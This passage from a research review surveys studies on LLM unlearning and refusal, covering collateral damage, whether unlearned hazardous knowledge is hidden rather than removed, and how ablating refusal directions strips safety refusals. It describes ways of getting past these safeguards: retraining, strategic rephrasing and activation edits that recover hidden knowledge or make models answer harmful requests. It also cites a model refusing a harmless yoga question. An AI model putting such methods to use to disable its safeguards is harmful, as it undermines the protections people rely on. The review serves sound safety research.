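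This is good evidence for the third link, and it comes from language models trained on real text. But as well as changing the overlap, masking concentrated biology knowledge in a small part of each network, so unlearning may have become easier because of where the knowledge was stored. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't change entanglement alone. The six models also fall into two groups, those with up to 40 per cent masking and those with 60 per cent or more, so the experiment is closer to a comparison of two conditions than to a demonstration of a smooth relationship between overlap and damage.

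The experiment didn't test capacity pressure. All six models had the same width, so comparing them can't show whether a shortage of dimensions or neurons caused the original overlap. If anything, the results suggest that width didn't determine the overlap, since a network of the same size could keep biology more separate than ordinary training did.

### Damage that fades with distance

The capacity and shared-content views predict damage to different subjects. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) assembled 100 forget sets, each with 50 Wikipedia passages on one of ten topics. They used three methods to unlearn each set separately from two models and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gives a text less probability.

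Gradient ascent without a retain term raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic and 2.4-fold on other topics. The order was the same for every combination of model and method. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the passages fell by 9.3 percentage points for the forget set, 3.6 for the same topic and 2.9 for other topics, so relatedness mattered much less for the questions than for perplexity.

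The capacity view predicts the damage to unrelated topics, but a crude method could cause it even if capacity were not scarce. The other two methods were much gentler, raising perplexity by at most 65 per cent even on the forget set.

A more telling result is that the texts themselves predicted much of the damage. Su and colleagues trained simple statistical models on features of the forget-set and test texts, such as their length, vocabulary and similarity in meaning, without any information about the language model's weights. For each combination of language model and unlearning method, the best predictor explained 53 to 87 per cent of the variation in relative damage on topics it hadn't been trained on. The distance in meaning between the two sets of texts was the strongest single signal. If the way a particular model happened to pack its features decided which topics suffered, the texts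 alone shouldn't predict the damage this well.

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured the decline in finer steps. They started with the biology questions in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and used a language model to generate roughly 350,000 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia articles at increasing distances from those topics. They then tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B. Every method lowered accuracy most near the target, and for nearly all of them accuracy recovered with distance. But all eight still caused some loss of accuracy far from the target, and two caused severe loss at every distance.

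The damage also dropped sharply just outside the target, with the articles nearest to the WMDP topics affected much less than the WMDP questions themselves. Rinberg and colleagues think the methods suppress particular wordings more than the concepts behind them. If so, a small effect on neighbouring subjects may partly mean that the methods removed little knowledge.

### Entities that seem unrelated

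Even if average damage falls with distance from the unlearned knowledge, a few unrelated things could still be severely damaged. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* describes a search for such cases. For each target, such as a country or a medical term, the researchers searched up to 100,000 other entities for those whose activations overlapped strongly with the target's, meaning a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in at least one layer after whitening. They then unlearned the overlapping entities and asked the model about the target, which they had never tried to remove.

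A second language model scored the answers from 0 to 1. Across 12 combinations of model, subject and method, the targets' average score fell by 0.331, compared with 0.082 for unrelated entities. Unlearning the same number of randomly chosen entities lowered the targets' score by 0.052. The worst result was for Llama-3.1-8B on terms for demographic groups, where gradient ascent reduced the score from 0.850 to 0.281. The model's wrong answers included describing Australia as a science-fiction film and a child as a web framework.

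In a subset of these demographic tests, stopping earlier didn't spare the targets, whose score fell at least as fast as that of the entities being unlearned. After one pass of gradient ascent over the data, the targets' score had fallen by 0.066 and the unlearned entities' score by 0.033. After eight passes, the targets' score had fallen by 0.855 and the unlearned entities' score by 0.800.

The random comparison matches the number of entities but not how thoroughly the model forgot them. If the overlapping entities were easier to forget, part of the difference would come from stronger unlearning. The pairs were also often related in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.66. A person reviewing a removal request might miss the connection because the names had very little spelling in common, with an average overlap of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

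A simple shortage of dimensions can't explain such large overlaps. Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and even the closest of several billion pairs of random directions in that space would have a cosine of only about 0.1. Something in the data, or in how the model processes names, must have made these pairs overlap so much.

The results also bear on the test proposed in the second section, that accidental damage should differ between training runs whereas damage from shared content should recur. The researchers selected overlapping entities in one Qwen2.5 model and unlearned them from another. Using the figures for all three subjects and both unlearning methods, the average fall in the targets' score in the 7-billion-parameter model was:

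| How the researchers chose the entities to unlearn | Average fall in the targets' score |
|---|---|
| Overlap in the 7-billion-parameter model itself | 0.24 |
| Overlap in the 14-billion-parameter model | 0.22 |
| Overlap in the 3-billion-parameter model | 0.12 |
| At random | 0.06 |

Overlap measured in the larger model predicted the damage almost as well as overlap measured in the model itself. Most of the damage therefore can't come from accidents of a single training run. The models in this family probably share much of their training data and split names into tokens the same way, so the common cause could be meaning or something as superficial as spelling.

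### Dual-use knowledge

The connection is obvious for dual-use knowledge. Ronchetti attributes the overlap to shared vocabulary, similar processing in the early layers and superposition. Only superposition depends on a shortage of capacity. He doesn't measure how much each cause contributes, but he argues that benign and hazardous uses diverge mainly in later layers.

His method, Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning, tries to prevent the damage without separating the knowledge first. He collects activations from benign queries in the same fields as the hazardous ones and finds the smallest set of perpendicular directions, V, that accounts for most of their squared length. He then filters each weight change ΔW, replacing it with

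ΔW (I − VVᵀ)

The filter removes any part of an incoming activation that lies along V. A benign activation that lies entirely along V becomes zero before it reaches ΔW, so the edit does not affect it. In the earlier equation for a gradient step, Ronchetti sets the harmful overlap to zero for a chosen group of texts.

Across four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, he found that 95 per cent of the benign signal took up 8 per cent of the dimensions, on average, in the attention outputs of the last quarter of layers. The remaining dimensions may leave less room for an edit than this suggests, because the figure comes from 100 queries. In the residual stream, 99 per cent of the signal from 500 queries took up 59 per cent of the dimensions. Directions that these queries don't use may also carry other abilities.

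The best-looking result is for Qwen3.5-4B, which complied with 3.9 per cent of hazardous requests after training with the filter, down from 22.5 per cent, and still complied with every benign one. However, a model can comply with a request and still answer it wrongly. A version trained without the filter also complied with every benign request, so this measure couldn't detect the damage that the filter was supposed to prevent. The model trained with the filter had also forgotten very little, since its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3 to 48.0 per cent.

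Granite-4.2-3B lost much more knowledge. The table shows its results on the same hazardous questions and on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects. Guessing would score 25 per cent on either.

| Share of benign signal protected | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 38.4% | 52.4% |
| 99% | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| 95% | 28.1% | 32.3% |
| 90% | 28.5% | 32.4% |

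General accuracy fell by nearly twice as many percentage points as hazardous accuracy. Protecting more of the benign signal preserved some general knowledge but also some hazardous knowledge, as one would expect if the two overlapped. Part of the decline in both scores could also come from damage to the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, since both tests use them.

Most MMLU subjects have little to do with cybersecurity, so shared subject matter is unlikely to explain all of this loss. The filter protected benign queries close to the hazardous ones, but the damage reached knowledge outside that protection. Either scarce capacity or an overly strong edit could produce this pattern.

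### Whether the damage shrinks in larger models

If scarcity causes the overlap, it should shrink as models get wider. *Knowledge in Superposition* examines this in 11 language models. Its measure is the fraction of an edit to fact i that also reaches fact j:

p(i, j) = (k_iᵀ C⁻¹ k_j) / (k_iᵀ C⁻¹ k_i)

Here k_i is the MLP activation from which the model retrieves fact i, and the matrix C records how such activations vary together. A value of 0 means the edit does not affect the other fact, and a value of 1 means it applies fully to that fact.

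Among 128 entities, most values were close to 0, and they tended to cluster more tightly around 0 in larger models from the same family. This favours the capacity view, although larger models differ in more than width.

A few pairs, however, overlapped strongly in models of every size, including models with different designs and training data. In the first layer of four models, p was above 0.95 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. Editing that layer to make Mayakovsky's native language French should therefore do the same for Bukovsky. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" were another such pair. The researchers attribute these overlaps to related content. But the names in each pair also end in the same characters, which may matter just as much in the first layer, where the model has hardly begun to use context.

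There seem to be many small overlaps, which shrink as models grow, and a few large ones, which don't. A single edit does most of its damage through the large overlaps, but the small ones matter when edits accumulate. A thousand edits in random directions, each with an overlap of p = 0.01 with an unrelated fact, would together move that fact about a third as far as one edit aimed directly at it.

*Knowledge in Superposition* reports the size of the overlaps but doesn't compare how much damage editing does in models of different sizes. Rinberg and colleagues measured the damage done by an unlearning method called Erasure of Language Memory in four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. The decline with distance was nearly identical in all four. This is weak evidence against scarcity as the main cause, because the largest model's residual stream is only 1.75 times as wide as the others'. The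 typical overlap between its unrelated features would therefore be only about a quarter smaller, and that difference would be easy to miss in multiple-choice scores.

Shared content, or at least shared wording, therefore explains the largest and most predictable damage better than scarce capacity does. Scarce capacity remains a plausible cause of the weaker damage to distant subjects, especially after many edits, but no evidence so far separates its effects from those of a crude unlearning method. Repeating Wybitul and colleagues' experiment with ordinary training at several model widths could help separate them, by testing whether unlearning biology does less harm to distant subjects in wider models.

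## Is unlearned knowledge removed or hidden?

The experiments in the previous section measured forgetting by a model's outputs, such as its loss on biology articles or its score on hazardous questions. A model can do badly on both while its weights still contain the knowledge. In that case, training has hidden the knowledge without removing it. (The model isn't pretending. Something in its computation now stops the knowledge from reaching the answer.)

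If a method only hides knowledge, its collateral damage may be quite different from the damage that removing the knowledge would cause. Hiding is also weak evidence that the knowledge is too entangled to remove without breaking something else, since current methods would probably hide it even if it shared nothing with the rest of the model.

### Facts that can't be inferred from one another

If an unlearned model can answer questions about the forgotten material after researchers retrain it on that material, this doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there, because the model may have learned it again. In October 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger avoided this problem by using facts that can't be inferred from one another, just as knowing one person's birthday doesn't help you guess another's. They retrained unlearned models on some of the facts and tested them on the others.

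Accuracy on the untaught facts returned to as much as 88 per cent of its level before unlearning, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on later work at Anthropic. A model that had lost the facts should have failed this test. The figure somewhat overstates how much survived, because it includes lucky guesses. If a model originally answered 70 per cent of four-option questions correctly, 88 per cent of that level is about 62 per cent, which preserves roughly four fifths of the original margin over the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

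Retraining on some facts brought back others, so the same change must have been suppressing many of them. Similarly, in Kodama and colleagues' Boolean networks, training on the retained clauses often restored the erased one. But the fact that one change suppressed many facts doesn't tell us whether those facts share directions or weights with anything else.

### Noise on hazardous topics

RMU is the best-understood case. It pushes the activations of hazardous texts towards random directions, and most of its effect on biology questions comes from the noise this adds. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the noise accounted for about 71 per cent of the accuracy lost on WMDP's biology questions and about 45 per cent of the accuracy lost on its cybersecurity questions. In an 8-billion-parameter model, it accounted for 57 per cent of the loss on biology.

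It is less clear why the rest of the accuracy doesn't come back. RMU changes what some neurons write to the residual stream, and a neuron that now writes noise may no longer write what it used to. That would remove knowledge, though only as a by-product of hiding it.

Multiple-choice scores can also exaggerate a recovery. In a small sample of answers that the 8-billion-parameter model newly got right, its reasoning supported only 40 per cent. The proportion was 63 per cent for questions it had answered correctly throughout, so some of the incoherence comes from the unlearned model itself.

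This changes how we should interpret RMU's very low collateral damage in Wybitul and colleagues' experiment. A method can cause this little damage if it mostly leaves the knowledge of biology in place and disrupts the model only when biology comes up. The low damage shows that the model can distinguish biology texts from other texts, which is much easier than separating its knowledge of biology from the rest of its knowledge.

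### Twenty-three models that had "forgotten" cybersecurity

Shone and Dunlap looked at a wider range of methods in their second post, from November 2026. They examined public models trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge. 凤凰网 reports that they tested 23 models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions.

In the usual test, a model answers with the letter of one of four options. Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25 per cent, about what guessing would give. Shone and Dunlap then dropped the letters and compared the probability each model gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the model had got right before unlearning.

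Such a count could be too high, because a correct answer may be more probable for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity, such as its wording. Selecting questions the model used to get right makes an overcount more likely. The natural comparison would be with a model that had never been trained on the hazardous material.

But the count also misses some hidden knowledge. After unlearning with K-FADE or CUT, the correct answer came first on only 32 to 47 per cent of questions. Unlearning had shifted the activations for cybersecurity questions in one overall direction, and removing that shift raised the proportion to 72 to 84 per cent. These models apparently aren't among the 14, although they had also kept much of the knowledge.

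凤凰网 describes two ways in which knowledge stayed hidden in the models. In some models, cybersecurity text triggers scrambling of the later computation, much as it does under RMU. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular kind of input sets it off. The methods that looked most successful on the letter test worked this way.

In the other methods, the answer seems to form partway through the layers, and the model suppresses it shortly before the output. Gradient ascent works this way, as do NPO and SimNPO, which penalise forget-set answers in a more controlled way, and TAR, which is meant to withstand retraining. All four strengthened a group of neurons that were already active on every kind of text, raising their activations 3- to 50-fold, and by a factor of hundreds under TAR.

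Turning up neurons that are active on all text may explain some of the damage to distant subjects described in the previous section. These neurons affect the model's output about football as well as viruses, so turning them up could harm both even if the subjects had no other connection. Such damage would not be evidence of crowded dimensions.

Removing a fact also seems to require changing more neurons than are involved in suppressing an answer. Each model has about 460,000 neurons, and in several models a few dozen of them suppressed some of the answers. For 15 of the 18 facts that Shone and Dunlap tested in their first post, they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons per fact. One of the facts was that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. After the change, the model named Borges, another Latin American writer, so it had evidently kept some related knowledge.

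The two figures suggest that hiding part of a subject can take a smaller change than removing a single fact, although they come from different experiments and the few dozen neurons don't account for everything that a model hid. Hidden knowledge presumably also keeps its share of the model's dimensions, so unlearning that only hides knowledge probably wouldn't relieve any crowding.

### Asking in a different way

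Researchers can find hidden knowledge without looking inside a model. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, compared six unlearning methods on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They taught it about 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers on each, and then tried to make it forget some of them. Nobody had written about these authors before, so the researchers knew exactly what the model had learned about them and when.

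Two of the methods work through the prompt without changing the weights, and they broke down as the number of authors to forget grew. The other four, including RMU and NPO, change the weights, and several scored above 0.91 on a standard measure of forgetting. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and compares the unlearned model's behaviour with that of a model trained only on the authors to keep.

Gupta and colleagues then tested those four methods on 40 questions about two forgotten authors, using a second language model to rephrase each question strategically. Depending on the method, between 72.8 and 84.3 per cent of the answers revealed some of the forgotten information, compared with 87.5 per cent before unlearning. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) presents the result as a gap between seeming to forget information and making it hard to recover.

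The percentages don't measure how much knowledge survived. An answer counted as revealing if a judge model scored it above 0.2 for how much of the correct answer it contained, and some prompts were multiple-choice, so a model that had never heard of the authors might also have scored well above zero. When the researchers checked ten answers by hand, they agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. Plain questions in seven other languages revealed very little, at 2.95 per cent. The suppression therefore carried over from English to those languages but failed when the questions were strategic.

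In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied how unlearning changes which prompt tokens most affect a model's answer. They identified these tokens by removing each token in turn and measuring how much the probability of the answer fell. They then compared the most important tokens before and after unlearning, using six methods and three language models.

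On questions about recent news, the two lists matched closely in 70 per cent of the cases where the model still knew the answer and 35 per cent of those where it had forgotten. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning works largely by breaking the link between certain words and the correct answer. Changing the prompt alone brought back much of the supposedly lost knowledge. But on WMDP's biology questions, the lists matched in only 24 and 18 per cent of cases, so the explanation is weaker for hazardous knowledge.

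They call the result a dilemma because existing methods tend to either leave knowledge recoverable or damage the model's general abilities. They attribute the damage to the way these methods penalise every token in the forget set, including common words that the model needs everywhere, rather than to entanglement. For example, a forget set about viruses also trains the model against "the" and "because". Penalising only the words that carry the hazardous content might do less damage, however much the hazardous subject overlaps with others.

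### Facts with many connections

If hiding depends on the structure of a model's knowledge, some facts should be easier to hide than others. Shah, Hu and Le (2025) tested this in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, using facts about Harry Potter and about US senators. For each subject, they built a network linking people, places and things that appear together in the source texts. A question scores highly if it names many entities close to the most prominent ones. They call this score entanglement, but it measures connections in the source texts, not shared directions or weights in the model. Of the meanings in the first section, it is closest to shared content.

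The experiments covered four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters and two unlearning methods. One method, WHP, retrains the model to give generic continuations instead of facts. The other combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained material.

Before unlearning, the models answered well-connected questions correctly more often, with average correlations between connectivity and accuracy of 0.39 to 0.51. After WHP, the correlation was weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After gradient ascent, it was negative in all eight combinations of subject and model, between −0.14 and −0.25. Shah and colleagues think this is because well-connected facts share weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly. They think WHP suppresses the answer but leaves intact the pathway that produces it.

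To test whether connections cause the difference, they rewrote questions to name more or fewer connected entities while keeping the meaning. For example, they replaced "the legislation" with the name of a particular bill. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after rewriting.

| Change to the question | After WHP | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| From few connections to many | 11% → 69% | 13% → 4% |
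| From many connections to few | 74% → 12% | 37% → 62% |

These effects are large, but they may not come from shared weights. Naming the bill gives the model a clue, which would help after WHP wherever the knowledge is stored. After gradient ascent, each extra name from the forget set could make the model more likely to recognise a forbidden subject and suppress the answer. We would therefore expect the reversal whether or not the weights are shared.

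The starting values are also puzzling, because after gradient ascent the models answered 37 per cent of the well-connected questions correctly and only 13 per cent of the poorly connected ones, the opposite of what the negative correlation implies. Correlations between −0.14 and −0.25 also account for only 2 to 6 per cent of the variation in what the models recalled. The work shows that the connections in a text help to predict what leaks, and that the direction of the effect depends on the method, but it is much weaker evidence about how the model stores the facts.

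### Why training would hide knowledge

If most current methods mainly hide knowledge, one possible reason is that removing it would do too much damage to other knowledge. Erasing knowledge of dangerous viruses, for example, would raise the loss on the retain set if that knowledge shares weights with the rest of biology, and the retain term would penalize this. The easiest remaining way to do badly on the forget set is to leave the knowledge in place and block it. Hiding would then be a symptom of entanglement, which Anthropic has described as an open problem for dual-use capabilities.

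The other possible reason is that the training objective doesn't require removal. Gradient ascent rewards a high loss on forget-set texts, and RMU rewards scrambled activations. Once the model has blocked the answer, erasing the underlying knowledge improves the score little or not at all. Training makes whatever small change improves the score fastest, and blocking a whole subject will usually take a smaller change than removing thousands of facts. This would happen even if the hazardous knowledge shared no dimensions or weights with anything else.

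Some evidence favours this second explanation. In Samanta and colleagues' autoencoder, training hid a feature just as readily when its direction was perpendicular to its partner's as when the two shared an axis. The fictitious authors in Gupta and colleagues' experiment point the same way. The model learned about them in a short burst of training after it had learned everything else, and no ordinary ability depends on them. If entanglement were the main reason for hiding, these facts should have been among the easiest to remove, yet all four methods left most of them recoverable. (The forgotten authors may still share weights with the other 198, whom the model learned about at the same time and in the same format.)

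Even if gradient descent involves no tradeoff between removing knowledge and hiding it, developers may in effect make one when they choose unlearning settings. They usually try many settings and keep one that lowers the score on hazardous questions without lowering scores on other subjects. If the harsher settings remove more knowledge but do more damage to other capabilities, developers will discard them and publish models in which the knowledge is hidden.

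Both explanations predict that unlearned knowledge will often come back. Its return is therefore hardly evidence for entanglement at all.

### Telling the explanations apart

A useful experiment would train directly for removal and measure how much the model's retained abilities decline. If they decline little, the old objectives were the reason the knowledge stayed in the model. If they fall steadily as the removal becomes more complete, entanglement is the better explanation.

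Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) ran the closest thing to such an experiment so far in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*. They noticed that most methods edit only the MLP weights, although the vectors that represent input tokens also contain knowledge. The vector for "Hogwarts", for example, may carry some information about Harry Potter. Suslik and colleagues broke these vectors down into shared components and subtracted those belonging to the target subject. They did this for 18 subjects, from Harry Potter to the Second World War, and changed at most 0.14 per cent of the vocabulary for each.

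To test whether the knowledge was gone, the edited models were trained on a few paragraphs about the subject and tested again. After edits with earlier methods, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct returned to between 70 and 76 per cent accuracy on four-option questions. After an edit to both the token vectors and the MLP weights, it reached only 35 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The next table shows the model's accuracy before this retraining.

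| What they edited | Target subject | Similar subjects | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token vectors only | 45.8% | 85.4% | 63.6% |
| MLP weights only | 43.8% | 75.1% | 58.7% |
| Both | 29.1% | 76.4% | 60.4% |

Editing the token vectors along with the MLP weights made the model forget more of the target and keep slightly more of everything else than editing the MLP weights alone. More thorough removal therefore doesn't always do more damage to other knowledge. Suslik and colleagues suggest that methods which ignore the token vectors have to change the MLP weights more aggressively to compensate. If so, at least part of the usual damage comes from leaving the token vectors unedited.

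Compared with editing the token vectors alone, however, adding the MLP edit lowered accuracy by another 17 percentage points on the target, 9 on similar subjects and 3 on general knowledge. The unintended loss was larger on similar subjects than on general knowledge, as the shared-content view predicts. So the results give some support to each explanation.

They also don't show whether the knowledge is gone. If an edit damages a model's representation of the word "Hogwarts", the model may be unable to retrieve what its later layers store about the school, and a few paragraphs that use the same word might not help much. The knowledge would then be hidden at the input instead of the output. The edited models' writing got worse mainly around words specific to the target subject, as one would expect if the edit had damaged the representations of those words.

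Wybitul and colleagues' six models differ in how separately they represent biology, but their loss on biology articles doesn't show whether unlearning removed the knowledge or hid it. Applying Deeb and Roger's test to each model after unlearning would give clearer evidence. If unlearning methods hide knowledge because removing it would do too much damage to other capabilities, facts about biology should be much easier to recover from the most entangled model than from the most separated ones. If they hide it because of the training objective, the facts should be about equally recoverable from all six.

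Developers routinely train dozens of unlearned models with different settings and publish one. The discarded models would be worth testing too. If just as much knowledge is hidden in the harsher versions as in the published one, then their extra damage came with no extra removal. If the harsher versions permanently lost more of the targeted knowledge, that would be the first sign of a real trade-off between removing that knowledge and keeping the rest.

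## Can refusal be separated from general ability?

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model but, as the previous section showed, often only hides it. Refusal is a tendency rather than knowledge, and it is much easier to remove. In many chat models, researchers can stop most refusals by subtracting one direction from the activations, and the models then do almost as well as before on standard tests. This is the best evidence for the separable-safeguards view, but it doesn't extend to every model or every kind of refusal.

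### Thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing a single direction, found separately for each model, sharply reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

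The table gives test scores before and after the removal for the largest model in each family. ARC contains school science questions, GSM8K contains math word problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
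| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

Scores on the first three tests hardly changed. On average, MMLU fell by 0.4 points, ARC stayed level and GSM8K rose by 0.3. Only Yi 34B and the smaller Qwen 7B showed changes that could be distinguished from statistical noise. TruthfulQA scores, however, fell in every model, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. A model that no longer refuses harmful requests may also be more likely to go along with a false premise.

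These scores are evidence that the removed direction isn't close to any of the features that the tests depend on. They aren't evidence that the models have spare capacity, because even a very crowded model should do well on the tests after losing one direction that isn't close to those features.

Arditi and colleagues also chose the direction in a way that favours a clean result. They picked it from many candidates, taken from different layers and token positions, as the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least. They describe the work as an existence proof and warn that the direction's meaning is unclear, since it might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

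### Damage from an imprecise direction

The usual refusal direction is a difference between two averages, so it includes anything else that distinguishes the harmful requests from the harmless ones. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that control refusal with fewer side effects.

In seven models with up to 14 billion parameters, removing the usual direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by an average of 5.6 points, while removing the more precise one lowered them by 3.1. In Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 61.1 to 52.8 after removing the usual direction and to 56.7 after removing the more precise one. A good part of the damage therefore came from removing other things along with refusal. The rest may be due to entanglement, or refusing a request and rejecting a falsehood may be partly the same behaviour.

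Wollschläger and colleagues also found that refusal depends on more than one direction. Every model they tested had sets of up to five perpendicular directions that each controlled refusal, as did any positively weighted mixture of them. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported more such directions. They suggest that wider residual streams leave more room for them. The stream has 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest. This would be an effect of capacity on a safety feature, though the models differ in more than width. Even five directions take up only about a thousandth of a 5,120-dimensional stream, so removing all of them should do little damage to a typical unrelated feature.

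### Perpendicular directions that depend on each other

The angle between two directions determines only what happens within one layer. Let v and r be perpendicular directions of length 1, and let x be an activation. Removing v from x leaves the signal along r unchanged:

r · (x − (v · x) v) = r · x

But even when v and r are perpendicular, the next layer can use the signal along v to compute what it writes along r. Suppose v represents "this request is harmful", and a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(v · x) and adds the result along r. A harmful request with a signal of 1 along v then produces a signal of 1 along r. If someone removes v first, the neuron outputs zero and the signal along r never appears.

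Wollschläger and colleagues took two perpendicular refusal directions in Gemma 2 2B, removed one throughout the model, and measured how strongly the other appeared in the activations for 128 harmful requests. In the later layers, removing either direction weakened the other.

They therefore proposed a stricter standard, called representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer in question,

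cos(x, λ) = cos(x without μ, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x without λ, μ)

where "x without μ" is the activation that the model produces when μ has been missing from all the layers up to that point. The comparison therefore includes any effect that μ has on λ through the layers in between.

The researchers found several refusal directions that were independent, or nearly independent, by this standard. Each additional direction had a weaker effect on refusal, but removing them together had a larger effect than removing any one. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more reduced refusal further than removing the usual direction. Removing several of the usual directions, taken from different layers, had no such effect. This suggests that the independent directions belong to partly separate mechanisms.

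The standard would also be useful for studying entanglement between safety and capabilities. An ability could depend on a refusal direction perpendicular to its own, and the ablation formula in the first section would then predict no damage. Wollschläger and colleagues compared refusal directions with one another. Comparing a refusal direction with one that carries an ability would test more directly whether safety and capabilities are separate.

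### Different reasons for refusing

Models can decline requests for many reasons, such as lacking the information to answer or being unable to do what the user asks. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, February 2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6.

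Unrelated directions in a stream of this width would have a typical cosine of about 0.02, so crowding can't explain the overlap. However, some of the overlap may be an artefact, because most of the directions come from subtracting the same average for benign prompts. Suppose the averages for two refusal categories and for the benign prompts all lie equally far from a common centre, in perpendicular directions. Subtracting the benign average from the other two then gives directions with a cosine of 0.5, even though the categories have nothing in common.

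Joad and colleagues found better evidence of a shared component using a sparse autoencoder. A core of features was active in many kinds of refusal, along with others specific to a category or style. Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused, including on benign requests. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model word its refusals.

Removing the safety direction stopped most safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests in the other categories, such as incomplete questions. Removing a direction calculated from all 11 categories suppressed refusal much more broadly. This broader suppression could be a loss of ability, since a useful model should notice when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. Tests like MMLU wouldn't detect the loss, because every question in them has an answer.

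A smaller experiment separated two kinds of refusal more cleanly. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as requests for its hidden instructions. The directions for the two kinds of refusal were about 75 degrees apart in Gemma 2 9B. Removing sparse-autoencoder features associated with harmful requests reduced refusals of those requests from 100 to 55 per cent and left refusals of questions about the model at 100 per cent. Removing features associated with questions about the model reduced refusals of those questions to 35 per cent, while harmful requests were still refused 95 per cent of the time. Each percentage comes from only 10 to 20 prompts.

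### Models that reason first

In an ordinary chat model, the decision to refuse or comply has to be made by the time the answer begins. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, and the decision can be made there. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, had four reasoning models write up to five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, and up to five answers from each chain. Answers based on the same chain agreed much more often than answers to the same prompt in general, so the reasoning influenced the decision.

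Removing a refusal direction made all four models comply with more harmful requests, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically reduced their scores on benign reasoning tests by 5 to 30 per cent, so a model that had solved 80 per cent of the problems would solve between 56 and 76 per cent. This is by far the largest loss of general ability in any of these studies. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is less cleanly separable in reasoning models.

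Another possible explanation is that the refusal direction is imprecise and carries part of the reasoning itself, especially if it comes from averaging activations over the chain of thought. Small disturbances also have more chances to derail a long answer. If an edit has a one in 10,000 chance of derailing the model at each token, it spoils about 2 per cent of answers that are 200 tokens long, but 39 per cent of those that are 5,000 tokens long. The same slight overlap could therefore be harmless in a chat model but damaging in a reasoning model. Removing random directions from the same models would help show how much of the loss is specific to refusal.

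### Refusal and moral judgement

If refusal drew on everything a model represents about right and wrong, removing it might damage the model's moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson (September 2026) examined this in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* and got different answers for different model families.

Moral distinctions formed early in OLMo-3-7B's training, and after refusal was removed, a simple classifier could still tell moral from neutral content with 100 per cent accuracy. It could also do this at every earlier stage of training that Reblitz-Richardson checked, so this may be too easy a test to detect modest damage. The model's own moral judgements are more informative, and their accuracy hardly changed (73 versus 75 per cent).

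The same edit reduced OLMo's refusal rate from 25 per cent to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, removing refusal also lowered accuracy on moral judgement from 75 to 60.4 per cent. Removing random directions left accuracy at 74.7 per cent, so the drop was specific to refusal.

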